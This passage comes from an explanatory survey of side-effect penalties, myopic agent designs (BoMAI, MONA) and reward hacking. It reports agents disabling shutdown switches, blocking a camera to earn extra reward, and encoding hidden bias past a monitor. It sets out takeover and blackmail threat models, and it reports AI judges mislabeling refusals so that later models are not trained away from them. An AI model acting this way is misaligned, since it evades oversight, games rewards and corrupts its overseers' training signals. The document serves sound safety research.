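The agent never performs the later tasks. Apart from the small payments before the end, this is a terminal-state valuation. The small payments come from reading $\gamma$ as the chance that the episode continues, so that the later task could begin after any step. They also remove a possible distortion. If the average value of the later tasks stays at $A$ throughout the episode, the discounted payments add up to $A$ however long the episode lasts:

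$$(1-\gamma)(A + \gamma A + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} A) + \gamma^T A = A$$

An agent that keeps its options open therefore gains nothing by rushing or stalling.

### A vase on the short path

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The short path takes four steps and breaks a vase on the first. The long path takes six steps and leaves the vase intact. Ten later tasks are equally likely, and three of them need the vase. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that any task that is still possible takes ten steps from wherever the agent is.

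The later tasks have an average value of 0.904 while the vase is intact and 0.633 once it is broken.

| Path | Current task | Later tasks, before multiplying by β |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.99⁴ = 0.9606 | 0.01 × 0.904 + 0.99 × 0.633 = 0.636 |
| Long | 0.99⁶ = 0.9415 | 0.904 |

The long path reduces the agent's reward by 0.0191 on the current task and adds 0.268β for the later ones, so the agent takes it once β exceeds about 0.07. If only one task in ten needed the vase, β would have to exceed 0.21.

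A large β can keep the agent from doing its task. If there were no way around the vase, doing the task would earn 0.9606 + 0.636β and standing still would earn 0.904β, so the agent would stand still once β exceeded about 3.6. Krakovna and colleagues set β to the highest value at which the agent still completed its task. This choice assumes that the task is worth whatever damage it requires, which a designer may not want to assume.

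### Taking away someone's lunch

The same reward gives the agent a reason to stop people from using things up. In one of the test gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a person who will eat it. Eating it would make any later task involving the sushi impossible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

Suppose two of the ten later tasks in our example need the sushi. Saving it raises the average value of the ten tasks from 0.723 to 0.904, and the agent will go two steps out of its way to do so if β exceeds about 0.11. We needed a β of 0.21 to protect a vase that mattered to one task in ten, so at that weight the agent would also stop the person from eating the sushi.

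Krakovna and colleagues call this an interference incentive. They test for it by removing the reward for the current task and checking whether the agent could earn more of the extra reward by departing from a default course of action, such as doing nothing.

Their solution is to compare the agent with this default, which they call the baseline policy. They work out what state $s'_T$ the world would have reached if the agent had followed the baseline for the whole episode. They then imagine a second agent starting from $s'_T$, and count a later task as done only when both agents have reached its goal. If nothing in the world is random, each task counts at the lower of the two agents' values:

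| Later task | From the agent's final state | From the baseline state | Value counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the vase, which the agent broke | 0 | 0.904 | 0 |
| Needs the sushi, which the agent took | 0.904 | 0 | 0 |
| Needs neither | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.904 |

Breaking the vase still reduces the agent's reward, but saving the sushi no longer increases it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, no policy earns more extra reward than the baseline. The drawback is that the agent also has no reason to prevent real accidents. If a cat is about to knock over the vase, the agent earns nothing for preventing that.

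Randomness makes the comparison harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a person walks in and knocks over the vase. The agent shouldn't interfere in those cases, but it should avoid breaking the vase in the other 90%. The designer therefore has to know what would have happened on this occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator.

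### Results on the gridworlds

The table shows the average number of interferences or side effects per episode.

| Extra reward | Sushi (interference) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
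| Future tasks, with baseline, estimated by a network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

In the box world, the agent has to push a box out of its way, and it can't return to its starting state whichever way it pushes. The agent with the older reward therefore takes the quickest route and jams the box into a corner. The future-task agent pushes the box to the side, where the agent can still move it. In the coin worlds, coins disappear when the agent collects them, so again it can't return to its starting state. The future-task agent goes around the boxes to avoid getting them stuck.

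The exact method ran out of memory in the world with three coins. A small neural network that estimated the values could handle that world but made more mistakes. These worlds are tiny, so the results were an early sign that the method would be hard to use in larger ones.

### Penalizing any change in ability

A year earlier, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, had proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). The agent receives some auxiliary goals, which can be random, and pays a penalty for changing its ability to pursue them. Its reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

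$$R(s,a) - \lambda \, \frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ (lambda) is the weight on the penalty. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most the agent could earn on auxiliary goal $i$ after taking the action, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. Suppose the agent could earn 10, 8 and 6 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 7, 8 and 9 after taking an action. The sizes of the changes add up to 6 and the do-nothing amounts add up to 24, so the penalty is 6/24, or 0.25, times $\lambda$.

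The improvement from 6 to 9 counts as much as the drop from 10 to 7. Turner and colleagues penalize gains because of cases like one of their gridworlds, where the agent will be switched off unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch increases what the agent can achieve later, so a penalty for losses alone doesn't discourage it. In their tests, the agent left the switch alone under the full method but disabled it under a version that penalized only losses. It also disabled the switch under relative reachability, an earlier method that penalizes an agent for making states harder to reach. In a world without randomness, Krakovna and colleagues' reward with a baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so we should expect it to have this problem too.

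A simpler version of AUP also disabled the switch, because it looked only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now can still disable the switch on the next step, so doing nothing and disabling the switch now seem almost equally good for its later abilities. For an auxiliary goal of staying on, with Turner and colleagues' discount factor of 0.996, this comparison gives a difference of 1, while comparing staying on with being shut down would give 250. The full method fixed this by using a model of the world to predict what would follow each choice if the agent then did nothing for several steps.

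In these tests, AUP gave no weight to what came after the episode. Every auxiliary value fell to zero when the episode ended, so finishing the task counted as losing every ability at once. The reward for reaching the goal was therefore $1 - \lambda$, and agents with λ above 1 never finished. AUP can still discourage an agent from breaking a vase, because breaking it lowers the auxiliary values during the episode. But only Krakovna and colleagues' method starts its later tasks from the final state.

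### When the comparison starts

The two methods also differ in when they start comparing the agent with inaction. AUP restarts the comparison at every step, while Krakovna and colleagues start it at the beginning of the episode.

Suppose an agent has to open the front door to go to the store, and the wind will break a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so under AUP's comparison the agent loses nothing by walking away. Comparing the outcome with never having opened the door gives the agent a reason to close it.

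But comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start causes trouble when the task is to change what would have happened. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so the agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to that baseline. Agents that used this comparison did this in Turner and colleagues' tests.

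Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is intact, so that it loses reward if it puts the vase back. The designer then has to say which effects are part of the task, but still doesn't have to list everything else the agent should leave alone.

### A test in SafeLife

SafeLife is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, and researchers measure how much it disturbs green patterns unrelated to its task. A small disturbance can keep spreading after the episode ends. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) explains that SafeLife therefore keeps the world running for some steps after the episode and averages the side effects over those steps.

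*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) said that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in worlds this large. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli adapted AUP to the game in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020). They first trained a small network to compress views of the game into a single number, and the agent's only auxiliary goal was to make that number high. The table compares AUP with ordinary PPO, which had no penalty for side effects.

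| Task | AUP's reward | AUP's side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher than PPO's | 28% of PPO's |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

A cruder method, which penalized the agent for every cell that differed from its starting condition, did better than AUP at avoiding side effects in two of these tasks, but the agent earned less reward. Where new cells appeared at random, this agent wandered and usually earned nothing.

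These results are encouraging because nobody told the agent that green cells mattered. But it's unclear why one nearly arbitrary goal was enough, and using four or eight made the results worse. Turner and colleagues suspect that destroying a pattern makes many different goals harder at once, and that the penalty happened to help the agent learn its main task, which would explain the higher rewards. The agents in the table were tested on the levels they had trained on. The penalty was also easy to set too high, and with large values of λ the agent stopped moving.

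### Which tasks to include

Using every possible state as a goal saves the designer from choosing tasks, but it treats trivial and serious changes alike. Suppose a vase can be whole or broken, and a table can be scratched or unscratched. Breaking the vase and scratching the table each put half of all states out of reach, so they count equally even though people may mind one more than the other.

A designer who knows what people usually ask for can use those tasks instead. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) does this for a robot that moves blocks between colored regions. A planner that considered only the current task cleared a space by putting a white block in the blue region, then had to move the block again when the next task needed that region. A planner that also counted the expected effort of later tasks put the block in the white region straight away, which took slightly more effort at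 first. However, a list of typical tasks protects only what those tasks use. If only one task in a thousand needed the vase in our example, β would have to exceed 21 to protect it.

### Whose options count

Krakovna et al. and Turner et al. both measure what the agent itself could still do. A capable programming agent might be able to easily extend tangled code that no person could follow, so leaving the code that way would barely lower its reward. An agent might also keep passwords or access rights because they would help it with later tasks.

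Researchers have tried measuring people's options instead, often using empowerment, which is roughly how much someone's actions influence what happens next. But helping one person can take options away from another. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, trained assistants in gridworlds where a user and a bystander each had their own goals. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that followed a reference policy, such as acting at random. Measures of which states are reachable can miss this loss, because a state may count as reachable even when only someone else can bring it about.

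Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to account for everyone. They measure a person's power as

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^2$$

where $C_h^g(s)$ is the chance that person $h$ will attain goal $g$ from state $s$, with a discount for delay. Someone who can attain any of eight goals immediately and for certain has a power of 3, and someone who can attain any of four has a power of 2. To combine several people, they use a formula that penalizes inequality. In its simplest form, it is $-\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-I_h}$. Two people with a power of 3 each give a total of 2. If an AI system doubles one person's goals to sixteen and halves the other's to four, the total falls to 1.68.

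Because the measure doesn't depend on which goals a person has, the AI could take one away and replace it with another equally easy to attain. Krakovna and colleagues had objected to empowerment for a similar reason: an agent could swap the sushi for a vase without changing the number of options. The formula also doesn't count goals attained after the AI's model of the world ends. If the model ends when the task does, the AI can again ignore what happens to people afterwards.

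Heitzig and Potham argue that such a system would tend to follow orders and accept correction, but their paper is theoretical and leaves testing to later work. An earlier version of the approach, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), included a gridworld experiment. It also warned that a system like this might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to be paused. The system might refuse because pausing it would take away some of the options it gives people.

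### How far this has reached language models

Language-model agents cause side effects in ordinary office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the model made a change that the user hadn't authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. Among runs that met the user's goal, 12.8% included such a change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. With those left out, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

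The benchmark checks each change against a list of what the user allowed. It therefore counts a harmless extra comment as a violation, but not an authorized deletion that makes later work impossible. Someone must also write a list for every task, work that the future-task reward was meant to avoid.

Other projects look at whether an action can be undone. *POLAR* (2026) gives each proposed tool call a graded score for reversibility and shows its side effects before the agent acts. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains a separate controller to choose whether an agent should ask the user, search for information, make a reversible change or commit to an irreversible one. To train it, the researchers save the environment at a decision point and try the alternatives from there. Judging reversibility could help an agent avoid deleting a database by mistake, but like the older reward for returning to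 the start, it doesn't by itself measure how much an irreversible action takes away.

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) applied a penalty with the same form as AUP's to a language model playing a text adventure. This cut the model's rate of ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7%, with about the same reward. But they replaced AUP's auxiliary goals with other models' ratings of each action, so the penalty no longer measures what the agent could still do.

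At least one project has trained language models to leave people with choices. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding assistant trained to write only the predictable part of a program and stop when the programmer has a real decision to make. Another model estimated how likely each continuation was, and the assistant learned to stop before the running product of these probabilities fell below a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the product is 0.73 after three and 0.22 after four, so with a threshold of 0.5 the assistant learns to stop after the third. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant 78% of the time and deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted from it. The study didn't test whether the finished program was easier to change months later.

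Zhang comes closest to measuring lost options directly, using time-travel stories. A solver calculates the best possible chance of success before and after each action, and any drop is counted as a loss from that action. The solver can calculate this exactly because each story has only a few facts and possible changes. For Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, at least 97% of the loss in the stories with a harmful record came from reading records. However, the lost options mattered to the agent's current task, not a later one.

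None of these projects rewards a language-model agent for the later tasks it leaves possible when an episode ends. A developer could do this for a coding agent by giving its finished code to other agents with a sample of follow-up tasks, then adding their success rate to the coding agent's reward. As a baseline, the other agents could attempt the same tasks starting from the original code.

This would be expensive and noisy. If follow-up attempts succeed about half the time, the average of ten attempts has a standard error of 16 percentage points. Pan and colleagues found that starting from an agent's own faulty code lowered success on new tasks by only 7.6 points. Reducing the standard error to 2.5 points would take 400 attempts for each piece of finished code, though training could average over many pieces and use fewer attempts on each. The developer would also have to choose who does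 the follow-up tasks. A very strong agent might repair faulty code so easily that the reward hardly changed, while a weaker one might struggle with it much as a person would.

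## Agents designed to care only about their own episode

Most remedies for end-of-episode myopia, including the future-task reward, make an agent care about what happens after its episode. Some researchers think this is more dangerous than the myopia. An agent whose score depends on next year's events can raise its score by gaining control over them, which might mean controlling the people who could switch it off or the computer that records its reward. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different goals would tend to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal.

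Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.6 a day for honest work. It could instead spend ten days taking control of the system that hands out its reward, earning nothing in the meantime, and then give itself 1 a day. Over $D$ days, honest work earns $0.6D$ and the takeover earns $D - 10$, so the takeover earns more only if $D$ is more than 25. An agent scored over 20 days would therefore earn more by working (12 rather than 10), while an agent scored over a year would earn more by taking control (355 rather than 219).

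Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that acts indefinitely but always plans a fixed number of steps ahead. With a limit of 20 days, it would never start a takeover that took longer than that to pay off, whether on day 1 or day 300. Holtman argues that overseers then don't have to look for investments by the agent that pay off only after the limit, and that mistakes in how the reward function values the far future do no immediate harm. Holtman adds that people could exploit the agent's short-sightedness if they ever had to fight it.

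A limit like this doesn't prevent a quick takeover, though. If the agent that is scored over 20 days could take control in two days instead of ten, it would earn 18 by doing so and only 12 by working.

### A sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) presents Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent designed to gain nothing from power in the outside world, even if it could get that power quickly.

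BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by printing text on a screen. The operator reads the text, types a reply and enters a reward between 0 and 1. The room has one door, and pressing the button to open it ends the episode before the door moves. Any remaining steps get a reward of 0. Each episode also has a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

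The argument for safety has four steps:

1. The agent chooses its actions only to maximize its reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves the room, which ends the episode.
3. By then, the operator has already given every reward for that episode.
4. Affecting the outside world therefore can't increase the total that the agent maximizes.

Suppose an episode has 100 steps and the agent receives a reward of 0.6 at each step. If it persuades the operator to leave after step 50 and copy it onto the internet, its rewards total 30 instead of 60, whatever the copy does later. The operator might come back the next day and give higher rewards as a result, but those rewards would belong to another episode.

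The second step fails if information can escape the room through the walls or the wiring, so Cohen and colleagues propose a room that blocks every known way for information to travel. The step also fails for most of the agents in earlier sections. A coding agent with internet access, for example, can change the outside world during its episode, and those changes can affect its reward before the episode ends. Short episodes alone would not make such an agent safe in the way BoMAI is meant to be.

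Even in the sealed room, the agent still has a reason to gain influence over the operator, because the operator sets its reward.

### What the agent has to believe

The four steps describe what would actually increase the agent's reward. But the agent acts on its learned model of the world, which may be wrong.

In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent might learn a model in which its reward is the number the operator enters, or one in which its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. Both models fit the agent's experience equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. Under the second model, though, the agent could gain by tricking the operator into starting something in the outside world that later changes the stored number.

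To discourage models of this kind, BoMAI favors models that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A model that may use $\ell$ memory cells during the episode gets an initial weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, where $\beta$ is a number between 0 and 1. Between episodes, a model can use unlimited memory. A model that freezes the outside world until the door opens only has to keep track of the room during the episode, while a model in which the reward depends on later tampering also has to compute what will happen outside. If that takes ten more cells, the second model starts with about a thousandth of the first model's weight when $\beta = 0.5$, and a ten-billionth when $\beta = 0.1$.

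The safety proof rests on two main assumptions:

- The agent's set of possible models includes a true model of the world. To be sure of this, the set has to be enormous, so nobody could actually run BoMAI.
- Every sufficiently accurate model in which the agent can increase its reward through the outside world needs more memory than a true model does.

Under these assumptions, Cohen and colleagues prove that as $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that the agent eventually uses only harmless models approaches 1. They also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes while it is still learning.

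The second assumption is the main concern. It seems plausible that modeling a room and a city takes more memory than modeling the room alone, but nobody has proved it for the models that matter here. Cohen and colleagues found that the better agents on a public leaderboard used more memory in larger environments. This supports the general idea but doesn't test whether a compact, dangerous model could exist.

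The proof also applies only in the long run. Cohen and colleagues expect the agent to learn early on that it gets no more reward once the door opens, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make plans there. They acknowledge that this part of the argument is informal.

### No reason to seize the world and no reason to spare it

The main objection is that an agent with no interest in the outside world also has no reason to protect it. Suppose the operator asks for a cancer treatment. One proposal would earn a reward of 0.95 but cause serious harm years later, and another would earn 0.94 and be safe. The agent would give the first. The sealed room doesn't prevent the harm, because the operator carries the answer out.

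Cohen and colleagues reply that people can correct such mistakes because the agent has no reason to stop them. When operators discover that a proposal was wrong, they learn more about the problem and can judge the next proposal better. They can also start a new episode and ask for the best argument against that proposal. The agent then earns its reward only by finding faults, whereas an agent that cared about its record across episodes might defend its earlier answer.

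This is a good reply for mistakes that people can find and undo, but it is much weaker for a treatment that harms millions of people before anyone notices, or for an engineered organism that spreads after its release.

The agent could also blackmail the operator by threatening to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the damage afterward. Cohen and colleagues answer that the agent can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. But the operator might carry out part of the plan without knowing it. To be safe, the operator would have to discard everything the agent produced in that episode.

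An indifferent agent causes harm outside its episode only when a harmful action happens to earn at least as much reward as a safe one. An agent seeking power outside its episode might look for harmful actions and resist anyone who tried to stop it. The case for indifference is therefore strongest for agents much more capable than the people overseeing them. It is weaker for an agent that might delete a company's database, because carelessness is a more likely problem there than power-seeking, and it would help if the agent cared about what happened afterward.

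### One step at a time

BoMAI is a theoretical design, but researchers have trained real models with an even shorter horizon. At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend by taking several steps that work only in combination.

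These are the quantities that ordinary training and MONA maximize when the agent chooses action $a_t$ in state $s_t$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ordinary:} \quad & r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \gamma^k \, r(s_{t+k}, a_{t+k})\right] \\
\text{MONA:} \quad & r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Ordinary training and MONA both start with the immediate reward, $r$ or $r^I$. Ordinary training adds the rewards the agent can expect in the rest of the episode. MONA replaces those with approval, $r^A$, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action led to. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer expects those benefits.

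MONA's horizon is a single step, so it is stricter than BoMAI's. BoMAI adds up its reward over a whole episode, so it could use 99 messages to win the operator's trust and exploit that trust in the hundredth. Under MONA, the reward for the hundredth message does not affect the first message's score in training.

The designer has to decide what counts as a step, which could be one click or an hour of work. Farquhar and colleagues recommend the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately. They also describe an intermediate version that counts rewards over a few steps before adding approval. In their tests, a longer horizon tended to improve performance but made reward hacking more common.

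### Blocking the camera

One test uses a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. The designers want it to deliver one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But the agent can block the camera's view with one box, push the other into the hole, and then push in the first box for a second point.

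Suppose delivering one box by the intended route takes 5 steps and the trick takes 15. The intended route earns 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 and the trick earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, so ordinary training favors the trick. Under MONA, the agent compares only its next moves, and the approval for each move is the value of following the intended route from there. If the agent moves a box toward the hole, 4 steps remain, so the total is −0.01 + 0.96 = 0.95. If it moves a box toward the camera and the intended route then takes 8 more steps, the total is only −0.01 + 0.92 = 0.91, so the agent moves toward the hole.

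*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures for agents trained with PPO. The first two rows come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, and the third comes from Heath's experiments.

| Training | Used the trick | Delivered one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

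Farquhar and colleagues also applied MONA to an agent that already used the trick every time. It unlearned the trick and learned the intended behavior about as quickly as an agent starting from scratch. MONA can therefore remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

The approval in the second row was ideal because Farquhar and colleagues calculated it from a policy that already solved the task as intended, but real overseers make mistakes. When they added a lot of random noise to the approval, agents needed a horizon longer than one step to do well.

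Heath replaced the ideal approval with two small classifiers, one predicting the chance of the intended behavior and the other the chance of the trick. The approval was the difference between the two predictions. The best agent never used the trick but rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most versions had a single run. An agent that fails at nearly everything has few opportunities to cheat, so the zero in the last row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

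### An agent that writes its own tests

In another experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on validity and correctness, but not on how thoroughly they checked the code. The code's score was the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed, minus 0.002 per character. The tests' score counted a tenth as much as the code's. The researchers told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at these problems to improve.

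After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command saved eight characters, worth 0.016 in reward. Later in training, it wrote code that returned a constant.

Both methods used the same rewards. The only difference was that ordinary training counted the code's score when judging the choice of tests, while MONA didn't. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents did better on the tests they had written, but the MONA agents did better on tests the researchers had held back.

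Under MONA, the agent had no incentive to write either easy or thorough tests, since the score ignored thoroughness. It probably kept writing reasonable tests because the original model already did. If the original model had tended to write easy tests, MONA might not have changed that. This is a small-scale version of the objection to BoMAI, that removing an agent's incentive to do harm doesn't give it an incentive to avoid harm.

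MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. Some agents wrote code that just listed the expected answer to each test. This was a poor strategy here because the reward penalized long code, not because of MONA.

### Why approval can't depend on results

A third experiment tests the effect of including real results in the approval. The model summarizes a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then uses only its summary to decide whether to grant the loan. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time.

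The ordinary agent learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries by describing the same finances more negatively for some nationalities. Its decisions nearly always matched the biased data, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged the summaries. The MONA agent's decisions matched the data about 70% of the time, the most possible without using nationality.

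The researchers then changed the approval: they gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, let the copy make the decision, and used the result as approval for the summary. The agent still had a horizon of one step, but it again learned to hide nationality, because doing so influenced the copy.

This is a problem for some remedies in earlier sections. If a successor runs a simulated business after the handover, or other agents try to extend a finished program, the first agent would have a reason to leave things in good condition, but also a reason to influence the successor in ways that nobody had approved. Relying on an overseer's prediction avoids that incentive but misses any damage the overseer doesn't foresee.

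The table compares the two myopic designs with terminal-state valuation.

| Harm | BoMAI | MONA | Terminal-state valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizing outside power to get more reward later | Prevents it if the assumptions hold | Removes the incentive unless one step is enough | Can create an incentive |
| Setting up a trick early in the episode and profiting later in it | Doesn't prevent it | Removes the incentive | Doesn't prevent it |
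| Giving a convincing but wrong answer in one step | Doesn't prevent it | Doesn't prevent it | Helps only if the valuation detects the error |
| Carelessly causing damage that appears after the episode | Doesn't prevent it | Helps only if the overseer foresees it | Helps if the valuation counts the damage |

### What MONA costs

An agent trained with MONA gives up good strategies that its overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging it in advance would probably have disapproved.

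The size of the loss depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval exactly matches the future value of each action under that policy. If the approval comes from an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Both results assume perfect estimates and perfect training.

When the researchers published MONA in January 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time, because those systems could do only limited harm. That advice may need revisiting now that agents find multi-step tricks on their own, such as the sham coffee sales between two GPT-6 Astra agents. An overseer who saw only the proposal to sell a kilogram of coffee for 12,000 dollars could easily have rejected it.

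*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety plans, lists short planning horizons among the designs meant to work even when nobody can detect bad behavior. But the core team behind MONA moved on to other work, and Heath's follow-up covers only the gridworld. Nobody knows yet how much performance a current coding or office agent would lose with MONA.

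### Myopic training and myopic reasoning

BoMAI calculates the best plan for its current episode, so its short horizon is part of how it chooses. MONA trains a neural network, and the trained network may choose in some other way that earned a high reward in training. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls the first myopic cognition and the second myopic training, and argues that myopic training may produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

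Training one step at a time can produce behavior that extends over many steps. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because they learned from text that people had planned.

The essay illustrates the difference with a button that gives an agent 1 point in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that counts only the current episode should press it, unless it reasons that the nearly identical agent in the previous episode must have made the same choice. In that case, this episode's total is 1 − 10 = −9 if both press and 0 if neither does, so the agent has a reason not to press even though it values only its own episode. An agent whose only goal is to leave the button alone wouldn't press it either, and that goal is also myopic.

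Uncertainty about the time can have the same effect, as in the essay's other example, where the button hurts only agents after step 1,000. BoMAI plans with only its most probable model of the world, so if that model places it before step 1,000, it ignores any chance that it is later and presses the button. A commenter on the essay points out that this doesn't help if the most probable model is the troublesome one, such as when the agent concludes it is probably in a simulation.

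The essay suggests building agents that never reason in these ways, an approach it calls "dumb decision theory". However, such an agent would sometimes earn less than one that did, so it could have a reason to modify itself.

In *MONA*, a blog post about their method, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe a related risk. A trained agent might have its own goals and use a single step to commit its later steps to them. The method doesn't reward the agent for this, but training doesn't discourage it either if the step also looks useful to the overseer.

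## Models that act on what happens to later models

BoMAI and MONA are attempts to build agents that pursue no goals beyond their own episode. Ordinary language models sometimes try to influence what happens after theirs, even when the task is only to choose between two labels. In July 2026, researchers from Anthropic and other organizations reported that Claude models often mislabeled another model's behavior because they objected to what later models would learn from the correct label.

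### Grading a refusal

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the person or company it was working for. In ten, the operator wanted help with experiments meant to cause distress in AI models, and in the other eight, with a system for monitoring citizens.

A second model, the judge, read each transcript and labeled it COMPLIANT if Sonnet had followed its operator's instructions and NON_COMPLIANT if it hadn't. Sonnet had refused, so NON_COMPLIANT was always correct. The researchers told the judge that it was a classifier in its own developer's training pipeline, and used three versions of the prompt:

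- **Standard:** Transcripts labeled NON_COMPLIANT will serve as negative examples, which discourage similar behavior in later models. The correct label therefore helps to train refusals away.
- **Reversed:** Transcripts labeled COMPLIANT will serve as negative examples. The correct label now protects refusals.
- **None:** The prompt doesn't mention how anyone will use the labels.

The table shows how often two of the judges gave the wrong label, out of 90 attempts in each version.

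| Judge | Standard | None | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.4% | 18.9% | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.6% | 27.8% | 16.7% |

Three other Claude models gave the wrong label 62% to 83% of the time with the standard prompt.

Some judges explained why. Opus 4.8 wrote in one case that the correct label meant "training future versions of me to avoid doing what I just did". A Sonnet 4.6 judge objected that later models would help surveil political dissidents. The judges may therefore have wanted to protect later models, the people those models would affect, or both.

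### Why the researchers reversed the consequence

The standard and reversed prompts have the same transcript, question and correct answer, and differ only in which label they say will lead to negative examples after the judge answers. If any mention of training made a judge confused or lenient, the judge should make about as many mistakes with either prompt. But Opus 4.8's error rate was 71 percentage points higher with the standard prompt.

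An experiment on other judges shows why comparing the standard prompt with one that mentions no consequence wouldn't have been enough. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked three models to label responses as safe or unsafe. With no stated consequence, a DeepSeek-R1 model flagged 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses. When the prompt warned that low scores would lead to retraining, it flagged 26.0%, which is consistent with protecting the model it was judging. But when the prompt said that high scores would lead to that model's release to millions of users, which is a reason to be stricter, it flagged only 23.3%. Mentioning any consequence seems to have made this judge more lenient. The Claude judges' errors, by contrast, depended on the direction of the consequence.

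In the version with no stated consequence, wrong labels usually came from generous readings of the question, such as counting a refusal as compliance with some higher rule. Opus 4.8 made far fewer of these errors when the correct label protected refusals, so the consequence seems to have influenced how it read the question as well as whether it answered honestly.

Lynch and colleagues chose transcripts about matters that Claude models often treat as morally important. Judges from four other developers gave the wrong label only 1% to 14% of the time with the standard prompt, but they might do worse on subjects that matter more to them. A few transcripts are also debatable, because Sonnet raised a concern or followed a later instruction. This ambiguity can't explain why the same judge changes its answer when only the consequence changes.

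The judges also had no score to lose. The experiment shows that they weighed what would happen after their task, but it does not show how much reward they would give up for it.

### Judges that could have declined

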